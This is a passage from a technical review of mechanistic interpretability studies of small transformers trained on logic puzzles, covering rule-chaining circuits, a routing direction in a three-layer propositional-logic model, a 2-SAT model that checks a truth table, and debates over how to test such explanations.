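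A circuit found in one trained rule-chaining model therefore shows one way to solve the task, and another model with the same design, data and accuracy may route the information differently. Copying each premise to its conclusion is the part most likely to recur, because it appears in Guo's model and in all three of Muşat's. The two-layer implication model also uses this kind of copying.

### Learning one link at a time

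Muşat also tracked when each part of a circuit formed in a 24-layer model trained on chains of four links, A→B→C→D→E. The model made little progress for about 450 passes through the training data. Then an induction head formed abruptly across layers 14 and 21, and the model could retrieve B. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 began using that result to retrieve C. Heads in layers 23 and 24 followed for D and E, the second much later than the first. The main path resembles Guo's final mechanism, with one head that connects the symbols of each rule and one more head for each link, but this circuit also contained parallel paths between the same positions.

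The model could learn in this order because its training targets included B, C and D as well as E. The first induction head reduced the error as soon as it could retrieve B, before the rest of the circuit existed. Muşat calls this an implicit curriculum. Each puzzle has easy and hard parts, although the puzzle as a whole is no easier.

To test how much the easy parts matter, he trained 64 models with one to eight layers on all the symbols of each chain, and another 64 on the last symbol alone. Every model in the first group learned the symbols in order along the chain, and the later symbols required more layers. No model in the second group learned the task, even though its chains had three links instead of five.

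The models in the second group all ended with errors above 0.7. A model that could identify the four chain ends but not match them to their starting symbols would do best by outputting their average, which gives an expected error of 0.75. These models may therefore have got stuck at the equivalent of Guo's guessing stage, though the error alone is not enough to confirm it.

Muşat's models output all the symbols of a chain at once, so they could not read back earlier steps. As in He and colleagues' parity experiments, feedback on intermediate results was enough for the models to learn without written steps to refer to.

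Easier targets are not always necessary. Guo's model learned to chain two rules with only the final letter as its target. In a related setting, where models combine facts learned in training, *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* found that including the single facts in the training data sped up learning but wasn't required. Easier targets may matter more for longer chains, because more heads have to work together before the final answer improves. Guo's and Muşat's experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether chain length is the reason.

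A model that is still guessing may thus be only a few hundred training steps away from chaining, or it may stay stuck however long it trains, and its accuracy looks the same in both cases. Muşat's results suggest checking whether the model can already produce the first link, which its score for the final answer doesn't show. Even a model that has learned every link in these tasks has only followed single-premise rules along one kind of chain. It hasn't had to choose between kinds of chain or check that two premises are both true.

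## A three-layer model that must find the rule and the fact before it answers

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, trained a three-layer transformer on puzzles that each contain two chains of rules. One chain ends in an "and" or "or" rule, the other has only single-premise rules, and the model has to choose between them. It learned to write correct proofs for both, and it uses its last layer very differently depending on which chain the query belongs to.

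### Two chains and a minimal proof

The main example, with ∨ for "or", is:

- Rules: K→D, D∨E→A, V→E, T→S, P→T
- Facts: K is true, P is true, V is false
- Query: A

The rules form two chains with no letters in common. In the and/or chain, K leads to D, V leads to E, and the rule D∨E→A joins the two branches. In the plain chain, P leads to T and T leads to S. Every puzzle has one chain of each kind, in this shape, but the letters change and the rules and facts come in random order. The query is the last letter of one of the chains, so here it could be A or S.

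D∨E→A is equivalent to two Horn rules, D→A and E→A, though it isn't a Horn rule itself. In other puzzles the rule is D∧E→A, which is a Horn rule with two premises. The puzzles also differ from SimpleLogic in listing some propositions as false. If V is false, nothing follows about E from V→E, so the correct output calls E "undetermined". Listing V as false therefore has the same effect on what is provable as leaving it out of the facts.

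The model has to write a minimal proof, which uses only the facts and rules it needs. For the example, the correct output is:

K true. K→D; D true. D∨E→A; A true.

The proof omits V because "or" needs only one true premise. If the rule were D∧E→A, the false V would be enough to leave A undetermined, and the proof would start with V instead. The table shows which letter can come first when the query is A.

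| Facts | Rule is D∨E→A | Rule is D∧E→A |
|---|---|---|
| K true, V false | K | V |
| K false, V true | V | K |
| Both true | K or V | K or V |
| Both false | K or V | K or V |

If the query is S, the first letter is always P, whether P is true or false.

Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model could copy its first letter from the query. Here the first letter, K, is two rules away from A, and choosing K over V also requires the truth values and the operator ("and" or "or"). The model has to work this out inside its layers before it writes anything. Once it has written K, it can look up K→D and D∨E→A one at a time. It therefore produces the first letter much like a direct answer and the rest like a chain of thought, which is why Hong and colleagues concentrated on the first letter.

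Getting that letter right doesn't always take much logic, though. If each fact is equally likely to be true or false, K and V have the same truth value in half the puzzles, and either letter is acceptable. A model that recognised K and V as the starting letters of the right chain but picked between them at random, ignoring the facts and the operator, would be right 75% of the time. Only a model that also handles "and" and "or" correctly can reach 100%.

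### The smallest model that learned the task

The model follows the GPT-2 design with causal attention. It has three layers with three heads each, a 768-dimensional residual stream and no feed-forward blocks. Hong and colleagues left those blocks out because the model reached 100% accuracy without them. They counted an answer as correct only if every token matched.

Each model trained on 2 million puzzles with letters drawn from a pool of 80 symbols. In the training data, 80% of the queries were about the and/or chain. The smallest model to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three heads per layer, and it did so in all three training runs. Models with two heads per layer typically scored above 97% when training succeeded, but some runs failed to converge.

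In the hand-built BERT, a feed-forward block computed the AND by adding up the premises and comparing the sum with a threshold. This model has no such block, so its attention heads have to handle "and" and "or". The minimal proof makes this easier because the model doesn't need to compute the truth value of A before it starts writing. It only has to find a suitable fact, preferably a true one for "or" and a false one for "and".

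The model outputs the query's truth value last, when the rest of the proof is already in its context. At that point, a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 2 predicts the truth value with 100% accuracy.

### A switch at the query letter

The first letter of the answer comes from the last position in the prompt, a marker that opens the answer. From there, the heads in layer 3 look at different things for the two kinds of query. If the query is S, they put over 90% of their attention on the query letter. If it is A, they put less than 5% there and attend to the rules and facts instead. (These figures are averages over 1,000 test puzzles.)

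Layer 2 determines which of these happens. At the position of the query letter, it writes a vector that contains a *routing direction*, $h_{\text{route}}$:

$$o(X) = \alpha(X)\, h_{\text{route}} + \text{other information},$$

where $X$ is the puzzle. The number $\alpha(X)$ varies from puzzle to puzzle, but it is positive if the query belongs to the plain chain and negative if it belongs to the and/or chain.

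Hong and colleagues first noticed this pattern by comparing the vectors from 200 puzzles, half with each kind of query. Vectors from the same kind of query pointed in similar directions, while those from different kinds had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions.

To estimate the routing direction, the researchers averaged layer 2's output over 1,000 puzzles with plain-chain queries. The letters differ between puzzles, so averaging mostly removes information about particular letters and keeps what the puzzles have in common. They then subtracted this average from layer 2's output in 500 other plain-chain puzzles and added it to layer 2's output in 500 and/or puzzles.

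| Query | Change to layer 2's output | Where layer 3 looks | First letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | None | Over 90% on the query letter | Correct |
| And/or chain | None | Under 5% on the query letter | Correct |
| Plain chain | Subtract the direction | Rules and facts | Consistently the correct one for the and/or chain |
| And/or chain | Add the direction | Over 95% on the query letter | Correct for the plain chain less than 10% of the time |

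Changing this one vector therefore changes both where layer 3 looks and what the model answers.

In the example with S as the query, the model normally answers P, but subtracting the direction makes it answer K. It can't have found K by working backward from A, because the query is still S and the subtracted vector, an average over puzzles with other letters, doesn't specify A. Layer 3 must therefore be able to recognise the and/or chain in some other way, perhaps by the word "or".

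This works because each puzzle has only one and/or chain. Once the model knows that the query belongs to that chain, the query letter no longer matters. The method is partly a shortcut, but it never fails on these puzzles. It resembles the shortcut in Guo and colleagues' task without distractors, where the model could find the end of the chain without following the rules from the start.

Suppose the puzzle also contained a second and/or chain: M→F, N→G and F∨G→H. The queries A and H would both produce the "and/or" signal, and the sign of that signal wouldn't determine whether layer 3 should start from K and V or from M and N. A model trained on such puzzles would have to carry more information forward from the query.

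The subtraction also suggests that the switch has a default setting. The subtracted vector is the average for plain-chain queries, so subtracting it from another plain-chain puzzle leaves a component of about zero on average, rather than the negative component that and/or queries normally have. The model still switches to the and/or chain, which suggests that layer 3 reads the rules and facts unless a positive signal redirects it to the query letter. The training data may have encouraged this default, since four out of five queries were about the and/or chain.

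### Why adding the direction doesn't work

The switch is not symmetrical. Adding the direction when the query is A moves the attention as expected, but it doesn't reliably make the model answer P. The model gives the correct letter for the plain chain less than 10% of the time, while picking one of the three starting letters at random would be right about a third of the time.

The reason seems to be that layer 3 attends to the right position, but the vector there holds little it can use. For a plain-chain query, layer 3 only passes on an answer the earlier layers have already computed. A linear probe on the vector at the query letter after layer 2 predicts the start of the plain chain with over 97% accuracy. When Hong and colleagues trained the same kind of probe to predict the correct start of the and/or chain, it reached about 94% on its training examples but only about 27% on new ones.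 The probe had memorised examples without learning a general pattern, so the vector doesn't seem to contain the start of the and/or chain in a form that is easy to read.

They also checked whether the model finds P when it doesn't need it. On puzzles with and/or queries, they trained probes at every layer and every position from the query letter onward to predict the start of the plain chain. The best probe reached 32.7% accuracy, about what a probe would get by identifying the three starting letters and guessing which one belonged to the plain chain.

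This explains the asymmetry. When the query is A, the model hasn't put P at the query letter, so redirecting layer 3 there doesn't help. In the other direction, layer 3 attends to the rules and facts, which come before the query in the prompt. Since attention is causal, the vectors at those positions don't depend on the query, so the information needed to find K is available even when the query is S.

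How the first two layers find P is less clear. If the model worked backward from S step by step, as Guo and colleagues' model does, it would reach P only in layer 3. But P is already at the query letter after layer 2, so this model probably does something else. It may recognise the plain chain by its form, as it seems to do with the and/or chain, instead of tracing it from S. The probes show that P is available by then, but not how it got there.

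### A partial answer and the letters that complete it

Layer 3 does more for and/or queries. The first two layers prepare a *partial answer* at the last position of the prompt, and layer 3 combines it with information from the rules and facts.

Hong and colleagues trained a probe to predict the correct first letter from the residual stream after layer 2. The probe was unreliable, but its mistakes followed a pattern. If the operator was "or", it always predicted a letter that the puzzle listed as true, and if the operator was "and", a letter listed as false. In the example, K and P are both true, so the probe could predict either, although P belongs to the wrong chain. By the end of layer 2, then, the model has information about which truth value to look for and which letters have it, but apparently not about which of those letters belong to the and/or chain.

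Layer 3 supplies the missing part. Two of its heads attend to the rules, and a probe on their combined output identifies both K and V as the starting letters of the and/or chain. The third head attends mainly to the facts. These are the accuracies of the successful probes on new puzzles:

| What the probe predicts | Where it reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "And" or "or" | Residual stream after layer 1 | Above 95% |
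| "And" or "or" | Residual stream after layer 2 | Above 98% |
| Both starting letters of the and/or chain | The two layer 3 heads that attend to the rules | Above 98% |
| Correct first letter | Output of all three heads in layer 3 | 100% |

The model could then choose its first letter by finding the one that the two sets share. The partial answer points to K and P, and the heads that read the rules point to K and V, so it would choose K. Hong and colleagues suggest a matching operation of this kind but say their evidence doesn't fully establish it.

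Matching alone would sometimes fail. If the rule is D∧E→A, K and V are true, and P is false, the partial answer points only to P, which isn't a starting letter of the and/or chain. The correct proof starts with K or V, so the model needs a way to prefer these letters even though both are true.

Adding scores would solve this problem, and a transformer does this naturally because every head adds its output to the residual stream. As an illustration, suppose a letter gets 2 points for being a starting letter of the and/or chain and 1 point for being in the partial answer:

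| Operator and facts | K | V | P | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or"; K true, V false, P true | 3 | 2 | 1 | K |
| "And"; K true, V false, P true | 2 | 3 | 0 | V |
| "And"; K true, V true, P false | 2 | 2 | 1 | K or V |

The highest-scoring answer is correct in each case. The operator only determines which truth value gets the extra point, and the calculation never computes whether A is true. These weights are invented, and nobody has shown that the trained model uses this scheme, but the example shows how a network without feed-forward blocks could handle both operators.

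### How much the answer depends on the partial answer

Hong and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the model uses the partial answer. They made pairs of puzzles that were identical except for the operator. While the model worked on one puzzle, they replaced its residual stream at the last position after layer 2 with the corresponding vector from the other. Accuracy fell from 100% to 70.87%, with a standard deviation of 3.91 points over three repetitions. Layer 3 therefore uses information from this vector.

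If layer 3 relied completely on the vector, it would treat every "or" as "and" and every "and" as "or", so it would choose the wrong letter whenever K and V had different truth values. Its accuracy would fall to 50% if each fact is equally likely to be true or false and the test accepts either letter when both are correct. Accuracy actually falls by about 29 points rather than 50, so layer 3 probably also gets information about the operator from somewhere else. The rules are an obvious candidate, because patching the last position doesn't change the "and" or "or" there, and two of layer 3's heads read from the rules.

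The evidence for the other half of the mechanism is weaker. A probe can read K and V from the two heads that attend to the rules, but no reported intervention changes these letters to test whether the answer changes too. One such test would replace the output of those heads with their output on a puzzle whose and/or chain starts from different letters. If the account is right, the model should then choose one of the new letters.

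The perfect accuracy also applies only to puzzles of one shape. The chains always have the same length, and every puzzle has one chain of each kind. The rules and facts come in random order and the model has to write the whole proof correctly, so it can't rely on their position or on crude shortcuts such as guessing from the number of true facts. The model has learned to handle "and" and "or" correctly in this setting, but this doesn't show that it can apply them wherever they occur in a proof.

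### Four families of heads in pretrained models

Hong and colleagues also studied three pretrained language models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, which have roughly 7, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used a shorter puzzle, with one rule in each chain:

- Rules: A∨B→C, D→E
- Facts: A is true, B is false, D is true
- Query: C

The correct proof starts with A. The puzzles were in English, and each prompt began with solved examples, six for Mistral-7B and four for Gemma-2-9B. The two smaller models only had to handle "or", while Gemma-2-27B had to handle both "or" and "and".

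Mistral-7B answered 70% of the "or" queries and 96% of the plain-chain queries correctly. The 70% is not very impressive, since picking A or B at random would give the right first letter at least half the time. Gemma-2-9B reached 83% overall. The main text of the paper gives 86% for Gemma-2-27B, but the appendix describes that model's accuracy as nearly perfect.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers changed the query from C to E, which changes the correct first letter from A to D, and patched attention heads between the two prompts. In Gemma-2-9B they identified 13 important heads, which they sorted into four families. They then tested whether these heads were enough by running the model on one prompt with all its other attention heads fixed to their activity on the other prompt. The model still favoured the correct letter by 94% of the normal margin. The last column of the table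 shows how this figure changed when they also fixed one of the families. A score of 1 is the normal margin, and −1 is the score when all the heads are fixed, which makes the model favour the other prompt's answer.

| Family | Heads | What they do | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads | 4 | Find the rule that concludes the query | −0.97 |
| Mover heads | 3 | Copy information about that rule to the end of the prompt | −0.40 |
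| Fact-processing heads | 4 | Find the relevant facts | 0.17 |
| Decision heads | 2 | Attend to the correct letter and output it | −1.11 |

The circuit thus goes from the query to the rule, then to the facts, and then to a decision. Further tests support these roles. In one, the researchers gave the rule-locating heads the key vectors from a prompt in which the two rules had swapped positions. The swap doesn't change the correct answer, but the model's preference for the correct letter weakened, as one would expect if these heads had looked up the wrong rule.

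Mistral-7B has a similar circuit. In Gemma-2-27B, some fact-processing heads affect the output directly rather than through the decision heads, and other heads attend to the words "and" and "or". *A Implies B* (2025), the final version of the paper, describes the mechanisms in the three models as "analogous but not identical".

Other studies of pretrained models have found a similar division of labour. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested two Qwen3 models and two others on 11 types of logical rule. They found that the facts matter mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. They also found specialised heads that attend to the facts again from the middle layers onward.

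### Are the large models more modular?

Hong and colleagues conclude that pretrained models divide the work into more separate parts than their three-layer model does. They also call the small model less "lazy" because it already has a partial answer after layer 2. They argue that the pretrained models do little processing before the query.

The evidence for separate parts is fairly good. Removing any of the four families from the test almost eliminates or reverses the model's preference for the correct letter. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when writing the rule that comes after the first fact, which is what one would expect if these heads had distinct functions.

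But the small model had little room to be modular. It has nine heads, fewer than the 13 in Gemma-2-9B's circuit, and its three layers allow only three attention steps in sequence. It also had to follow chains of two rules and handle both operators. Its heads may share several jobs because Hong and colleagues chose the smallest model that could solve the task. A larger model trained on the same puzzles might separate those jobs, so the comparison can't show that pretraining caused the difference.

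The claim about laziness is harder to support, because the main patching experiment can't detect work the model does before it reaches the query. The two prompts are identical up to the query letter, and attention is causal, so all the vectors before that letter are identical too. Patching them would change nothing, even if the model had already combined the rules and facts there. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in Mistral-7B, where the circuit they found starts at layer 9 and earlier layers may already have processed the rules and facts considerably.

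The partial answer isn't clear evidence that the small model works ahead, either, because it appears at the last position of the prompt, after the query, even though it appears in an early layer. The routing experiment is better evidence. When the query is S, the model still has enough information about the and/or chain to answer for it as soon as the switch changes. But when the query is A, probes can't find the start of the plain chain, so in that case the small model, too, seems to work on the chain only after the query.

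The pretrained models were also given solved examples before each puzzle, which they may have used to infer what kind of answer to give. The small model had learned the format in training, and that every puzzle has exactly two chains. A fairer comparison would train models of several sizes on the shorter puzzle and run the same patching tests on all of them. One could also look for a routing direction in Gemma-2-9B. Its rule-locating heads appear to find the particular rule that concludes the query, while the small model only has to identify which kind of chain the query is about. If so, a second "or" rule in the prompt should cause far fewer errors in Gemma than in the small model.

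## A two-layer model that decides 2-SAT by trying every assignment

In Hong and colleagues' puzzles, the small model had to handle only one "and" or "or" rule at a time. Solving a 2-SAT puzzle means deciding whether a whole set of "or" statements can be true together. Each statement is equivalent to two if-then rules, so a model could find the answer by chaining rules. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on such puzzles and found that its method instead amounted to writing out a truth table. They also proposed four tests for explanations of this kind. When they applied the tests to two descriptions of the same neurons, the one that predicted the neurons less accurately was better at predicting the model's answers.

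### Two ways to solve a 2-SAT puzzle

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins two literals with "or", and a literal is either a variable, such as a, or its negation, ¬a. An assignment makes each variable true or false. The formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes every clause true. Take this example:

(a∨b) ∧ (¬a∨b) ∧ (¬b∨c) ∧ (¬b∨¬c)

If a∨b holds and a is false, then b must be true. Likewise, if b is false, then a must be true. The clause therefore says the same as the two rules ¬a→b and ¬b→a. The other clauses work in the same way:

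| Clause | Equivalent rules |
|---|---|
| a∨b | ¬a→b, ¬b→a |
| ¬a∨b | a→b, ¬b→¬a |
| ¬b∨c | b→c, ¬c→¬b |
| ¬b∨¬c | b→¬c, c→¬b |

If we treat ¬a as a separate proposition from a, these are ordinary single-premise rules, and we can chain them. Suppose b is true. Then b→c gives c, and c→¬b gives ¬b, so b cannot be true. Now suppose b is false. Then ¬b→a gives a, and a→b gives b, so b cannot be false either. The formula is unsatisfiable.

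A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable implies its negation and the negation implies the variable. One implication alone is not enough. Without the last clause, ¬b still implies b, so b must be true. But b implies only c, so there is no contradiction and the shorter formula is satisfiable.

The other method is to try all the assignments:

| a | b | c | A clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
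| T | T | T | ¬b∨¬c |
| T | T | F | ¬b∨c |
| T | F | T | ¬a∨b |
| T | F | F | ¬a∨b |
| F | T | T | ¬b∨¬c |
| F | T | F | ¬b∨c |
| F | F | T | a∨b |
| F | F | F | a∨b |

Every row of the truth table violates a clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the last clause, the first and fifth rows would satisfy it. This method only requires checking whether each row violates a clause, not deriving one literal from another, and all the rows can be checked at the same time.

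### Collecting the clauses

Palumbo and colleagues randomly generated two million formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables, which we can call a to e. Half were satisfiable and half were not, and they used a solver to label them. They trained the model on 60% of the formulas. The model reads a formula as 41 tokens, ending in a colon, and then immediately outputs a single token for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

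The model has two layers with causal attention, with one attention head in the first layer and four in the second. Each layer has a feed-forward block with 512 hidden neurons. The model classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the literal just before it, so the vector at that position represents the whole clause. The head finds the other literal mostly by its position and by avoiding brackets, whereas the lookups in earlier sections depended on matching letters. Palumbo and colleagues calculated the lowest possible attention weights over all formulas and found that most of the attention stays within the clause whatever the literals are. The first clause is an exception, but its remaining attention can only go to the opening bracket, which contains no useful information.

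To chain b→c and c→¬b, the model would have to combine two clauses that share the variable c. The first layer seems to do little of this. Palumbo and colleagues replaced the layer's output at each second literal with a standard vector for that clause, computed without attention to the other clauses, and its output everywhere else with an average. This changed about 4% of the model's answers, so the first layer must pass on some useful information that the replacement leaves out, but the model's answer rarely depends on it.

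### A truth table in 34 neurons

The second layer determines at the colon token whether the formula is satisfiable. Its heads attend mainly to the second literal of each clause, where the clause information is stored. Each head attends more to clauses with certain literals, but Palumbo and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences, because they obscure the algorithm more than they explain it. The heads can be understood only together with the feed-forward block.

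The second layer's attention always pushes the verdict towards "unsatisfiable", lowering the score for "satisfiable" by up to about 6 units. The model can therefore answer "satisfiable" only if the feed-forward block raises the score again. Only 34 of the block's 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the verdict, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable".

These neurons respond to particular assignments. Neuron 10, for example, is typically active if the formula is true under the assignment TFFFF, where a is true and b through e are false. Together, the neurons cover the truth table's 32 rows.

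Palumbo and colleagues show how a single neuron could check a row. An assignment satisfies a formula if none of the clauses are false under it. The attention heads average information from the clauses, so the neuron's input can depend on how many clauses of each kind the formula contains. Suppose a neuron ignores clauses that are true under TFFFF and receives a strong negative input from those that are false, such as b∨c. As an illustration, its activation could be

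$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(2 - 100 \cdot \frac{k}{10}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of the ten clauses that are false under TFFFF. If $k$ is 0, the activation is 2. A single false clause makes the value in brackets −8, so the activation is 0.

The output then works roughly like an "or". Each of the 34 neurons raises the score for "satisfiable" by at least 2.9 units per unit of activation, so one neuron with an activation of about 2 can reverse the default verdict. Activations don't always get that high, and neuron 10, for example, averages about 1.5 on formulas that TFFFF satisfies. The model therefore sometimes needs moderate activation in several neurons, which may be why different neurons respond to some of the same assignments.

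This method differs from rule chaining and from the statistical shortcuts that BERT learned on SimpleLogic. Checking all 32 assignments gives the right answer for any five-variable formula, however it was generated. But the trained model only approximates this method, and Palumbo and colleagues tested it on formulas from the same generator as its training data.

### Why the method cannot scale

Each new variable doubles the number of rows. Ten variables give 1,024 rows, twice the number of hidden neurons in the block. Twenty give more than a million, and 30, the largest number of propositions in SimpleLogic, give more than a billion. Some neurons here cover more than one row, but if each neuron covers only a few, the number of neurons must still grow exponentially.

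The work needed for chaining grows much more slowly. A formula with 30 variables has 60 literals, and each clause adds two rules. A chaining program can solve the formula in time proportional to the formula's length.

The truth table suits a two-layer model. Guo and colleagues' model needed three layers to follow two rules, and even the small example above takes two rules in each direction to expose the contradiction. A truth table takes only one check per row and a final "or", however long the chains of implications are. This may explain why training produced this method, though the experiment doesn't show what a deeper model would learn.

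A fixed number of layers probably can't chain rules for formulas of every size, either, because 2-SAT is as hard as reachability. Writing out intermediate steps is more practical, and *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) proves that a transformer can follow a backtracking SAT solver this way.

### Four tests for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their account of the model as a short program with the same stages. The first stage lists the clauses, the second predicts which of the 34 neurons are active, and the third outputs "satisfiable" if any of them are.

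To compare the program with the model, they needed translations in both directions. One reads symbols from the model's vectors, for instance by finding the standard clause vector most similar to the vector at a second literal. The other turns symbols back into vectors. Their four tests use these translations in different ways:

- *Component equivalence* checks one stage at a time. It gives a stage of the program the correct input, read from the model, and checks whether the output matches the model's at the same point.
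- *Prefix equivalence* runs the program from the beginning up to that point, so any earlier mistakes carry over.
- *Component replaceability* replaces one stage of the model with the matching stage of the program, then checks whether the model's final answer stays the same.
- *Prefix replaceability* replaces everything up to that point.

The two equivalence tests therefore compare internal states, while the two replaceability tests compare final answers. At the last stage, the internal state is the final answer, so both kinds of test compare the same thing.

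The researchers tried two versions of the second stage. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. For neuron 10, the list is TFFFF, TFTFF and TTFFF. But satisfying assignments can also make a neuron less active, so the other version uses small decision trees, which can include exceptions. It predicts, for example, that neuron 36 is active if TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not.

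The table gives the error rates in percent. Each rate is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, so even a perfect match has a rate slightly above zero.

| Test | Clauses | Neurons, simple lists | Neurons, decision trees | Answer, simple lists | Answer, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
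| Prefix replaceability | 4.18 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| Component replaceability | 4.18 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The clauses matched perfectly on the test formulas, ignoring the order of the two literals. The error rates for the neurons look high partly because a single wrong prediction among the 34 neurons counts as an error for the whole formula.

The component tests alone can understate a program's error, because small errors can accumulate across stages. If each of 20 stages has an error rate of 5%, the whole program could be wrong on every input, and the component results would not rule this out. Palumbo and colleagues showed this problem by replacing 1% of the clauses in the first stage with random ones. With the decision trees, the final answer's error rate in the prefix equivalence test rose from 1.28% to 3.15%, while the first stage's error rate in the component equivalence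 test stayed at 0.43%.

The decision trees get at least one neuron wrong in about 18% of formulas, but the final answer is wrong in only about 1%. Many neuron errors don't change the answer because the "or" depends only on whether at least one neuron is active.

### When the worse description gives better answers

The decision trees predict the neurons better than the simple lists do, with an error rate of 18.2% instead of 30.9%. But they reproduce the model's answers less accurately, with an error rate of 1.28% instead of 0.29%. The assignments Palumbo and colleagues list for each neuron suggest why.

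The simple lists together contain all 32 assignments, so the "or" over them is true exactly when the formula is satisfiable, even if the predictions for individual neurons are wrong. The program is therefore a correct 2-SAT solver. It probably disagrees with the model mainly on formulas that the model gets wrong, which make up 0.24% of the original test set.

None of the decision trees predicts that a neuron will be active because TFTFF or TTTFT satisfies the formula, although some list these assignments as exceptions. If a formula's only satisfying assignment is one of these two, the program wrongly answers "unsatisfiable". The real model can still classify such a formula correctly, because its neurons can respond in ways that the small trees don't capture.

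Judging by answers alone would therefore favour the simple lists for a reason that has little to do with the neurons. Any correct solver, including one that chains implications, would match an accurate model's answers just as well, so the evidence for the truth table has to come from inside the model.

The replaceability tests for the neurons provide little of this internal evidence. When the program predicts that a neuron is active, the researchers set its activation to 2, although the equivalence tests count a neuron as active above 0.5. Setting one neuron to 2 is roughly enough to make the model answer "satisfiable", so replacing the neurons gives almost the same result as comparing the program's final answer with the model's. That is why the same 0.29% and 1.28% appear in several places in the table.

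Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. This means the strength of the real neurons' activity matters, not just whether they are on or off. The truth table is a good outline of the computation, but the program leaves out part of how the model adds up the evidence.

Still, this account has stronger support than the account of the chain-writing circuit, which Maltoni and Ferrara only inspected. Palumbo and colleagues measured how often their description was wrong at each stage, which shows where it needs more detail.

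### How a flexible mapping can make any algorithm fit

All four tests depend on the translation between vectors and symbols. If the translation can do arbitrary calculations, it can make a wrong explanation look right. Palumbo and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in which a network computes 1/x as an intermediate value but an explanation claims that the value is x. A translation that takes reciprocals can convert one into the other, so the wrong explanation passes. If the translation has to be linear, the explanation fails, because x is not a linear function of 1/x.

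*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result about a common way of matching networks to algorithms. Researchers first choose a mapping that rearranges a layer's vector so that separate parts stand for the algorithm's variables. They then replace one part with its value from another input and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

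The theorem states that if the mapping can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. It requires these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
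- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions show how the mapping can do the algorithm's computation itself. It can identify the input from the layer's vector and compute whatever variables the algorithm needs. After a patch, it can produce a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. If the 2-SAT model met the conditions, a complicated enough mapping would make the model appear to chain implications, even though the mapping would be doing the chaining.

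Sutter and colleagues also found such matches in practice. In one task, a language model completes a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Using a small neural network as the mapping, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to language models with random weights. They also matched it to trained models that were too small to do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

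Restricting the mapping to linear functions gave a more plausible result. In a model with 410 million parameters, the match improved during training roughly as the model learned the task. But some networks don't store the relevant information linearly, so a linear mapping may miss information they use, while an unrestricted mapping can find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They recommend a linear mapping if there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they recommend balancing the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to choose the balance.

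### Which mappings to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute that it makes the method empty. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any reversible mapping connects them, because the mapping shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. Such a mapping may explain very little, though. People usually want an explanation to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, which requires the mapping to fit how the network itself works.

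This gives a reason to prefer simple mappings and a way to check them. Linear mappings are a plausible starting point because later parts of a network can easily use linearly available information. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. They expect the right restriction on mappings to depend on the kind of network and task.

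Sutter and colleagues' own results support using new cases as a check. Their non-linear mapping gave a poor match on names it had not seen in training. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names, but a description of the model's general method should not depend on which names are used.

Even a simple mapping may not be the only explanation of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every group of neurons. They tested two algorithms and found that each perfectly matched several parts of the network.

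The 2-SAT account avoids the worst of this problem because its two translations are too simple to find a chain of implications or work out whether a formula is satisfiable. One compares vectors with a list of standard clauses, and the other checks whether each neuron's activation is above 0.5.

The account would also be easy to test by disabling neuron 317, which both descriptions list as the only neuron that responds to TFFFT. If the truth-table account is right, the model should then misclassify as unsatisfiable mainly those formulas that only TFFFT satisfies. If the model instead chained implications, disabling one neuron would not obviously cause errors on just those formulas.

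## Horn-rule models from 8 to 128 layers, trained with the shortcuts reduced

A truth table is impractical for large SimpleLogic puzzles, so a model that answers them directly needs another method. BERT relied at least partly on statistical cues, and its accuracy collapsed on deep puzzles from a new generator. Vompa and Tammet used the same generators but weakened the cues, changed the training method and then gave the model up to 16 times as many layers. Their deepest models answer almost every puzzle correctly without writing out any steps, even when the puzzles come from a different generator, as long as the proofs are no deeper than those used in training.

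### The model and its tests

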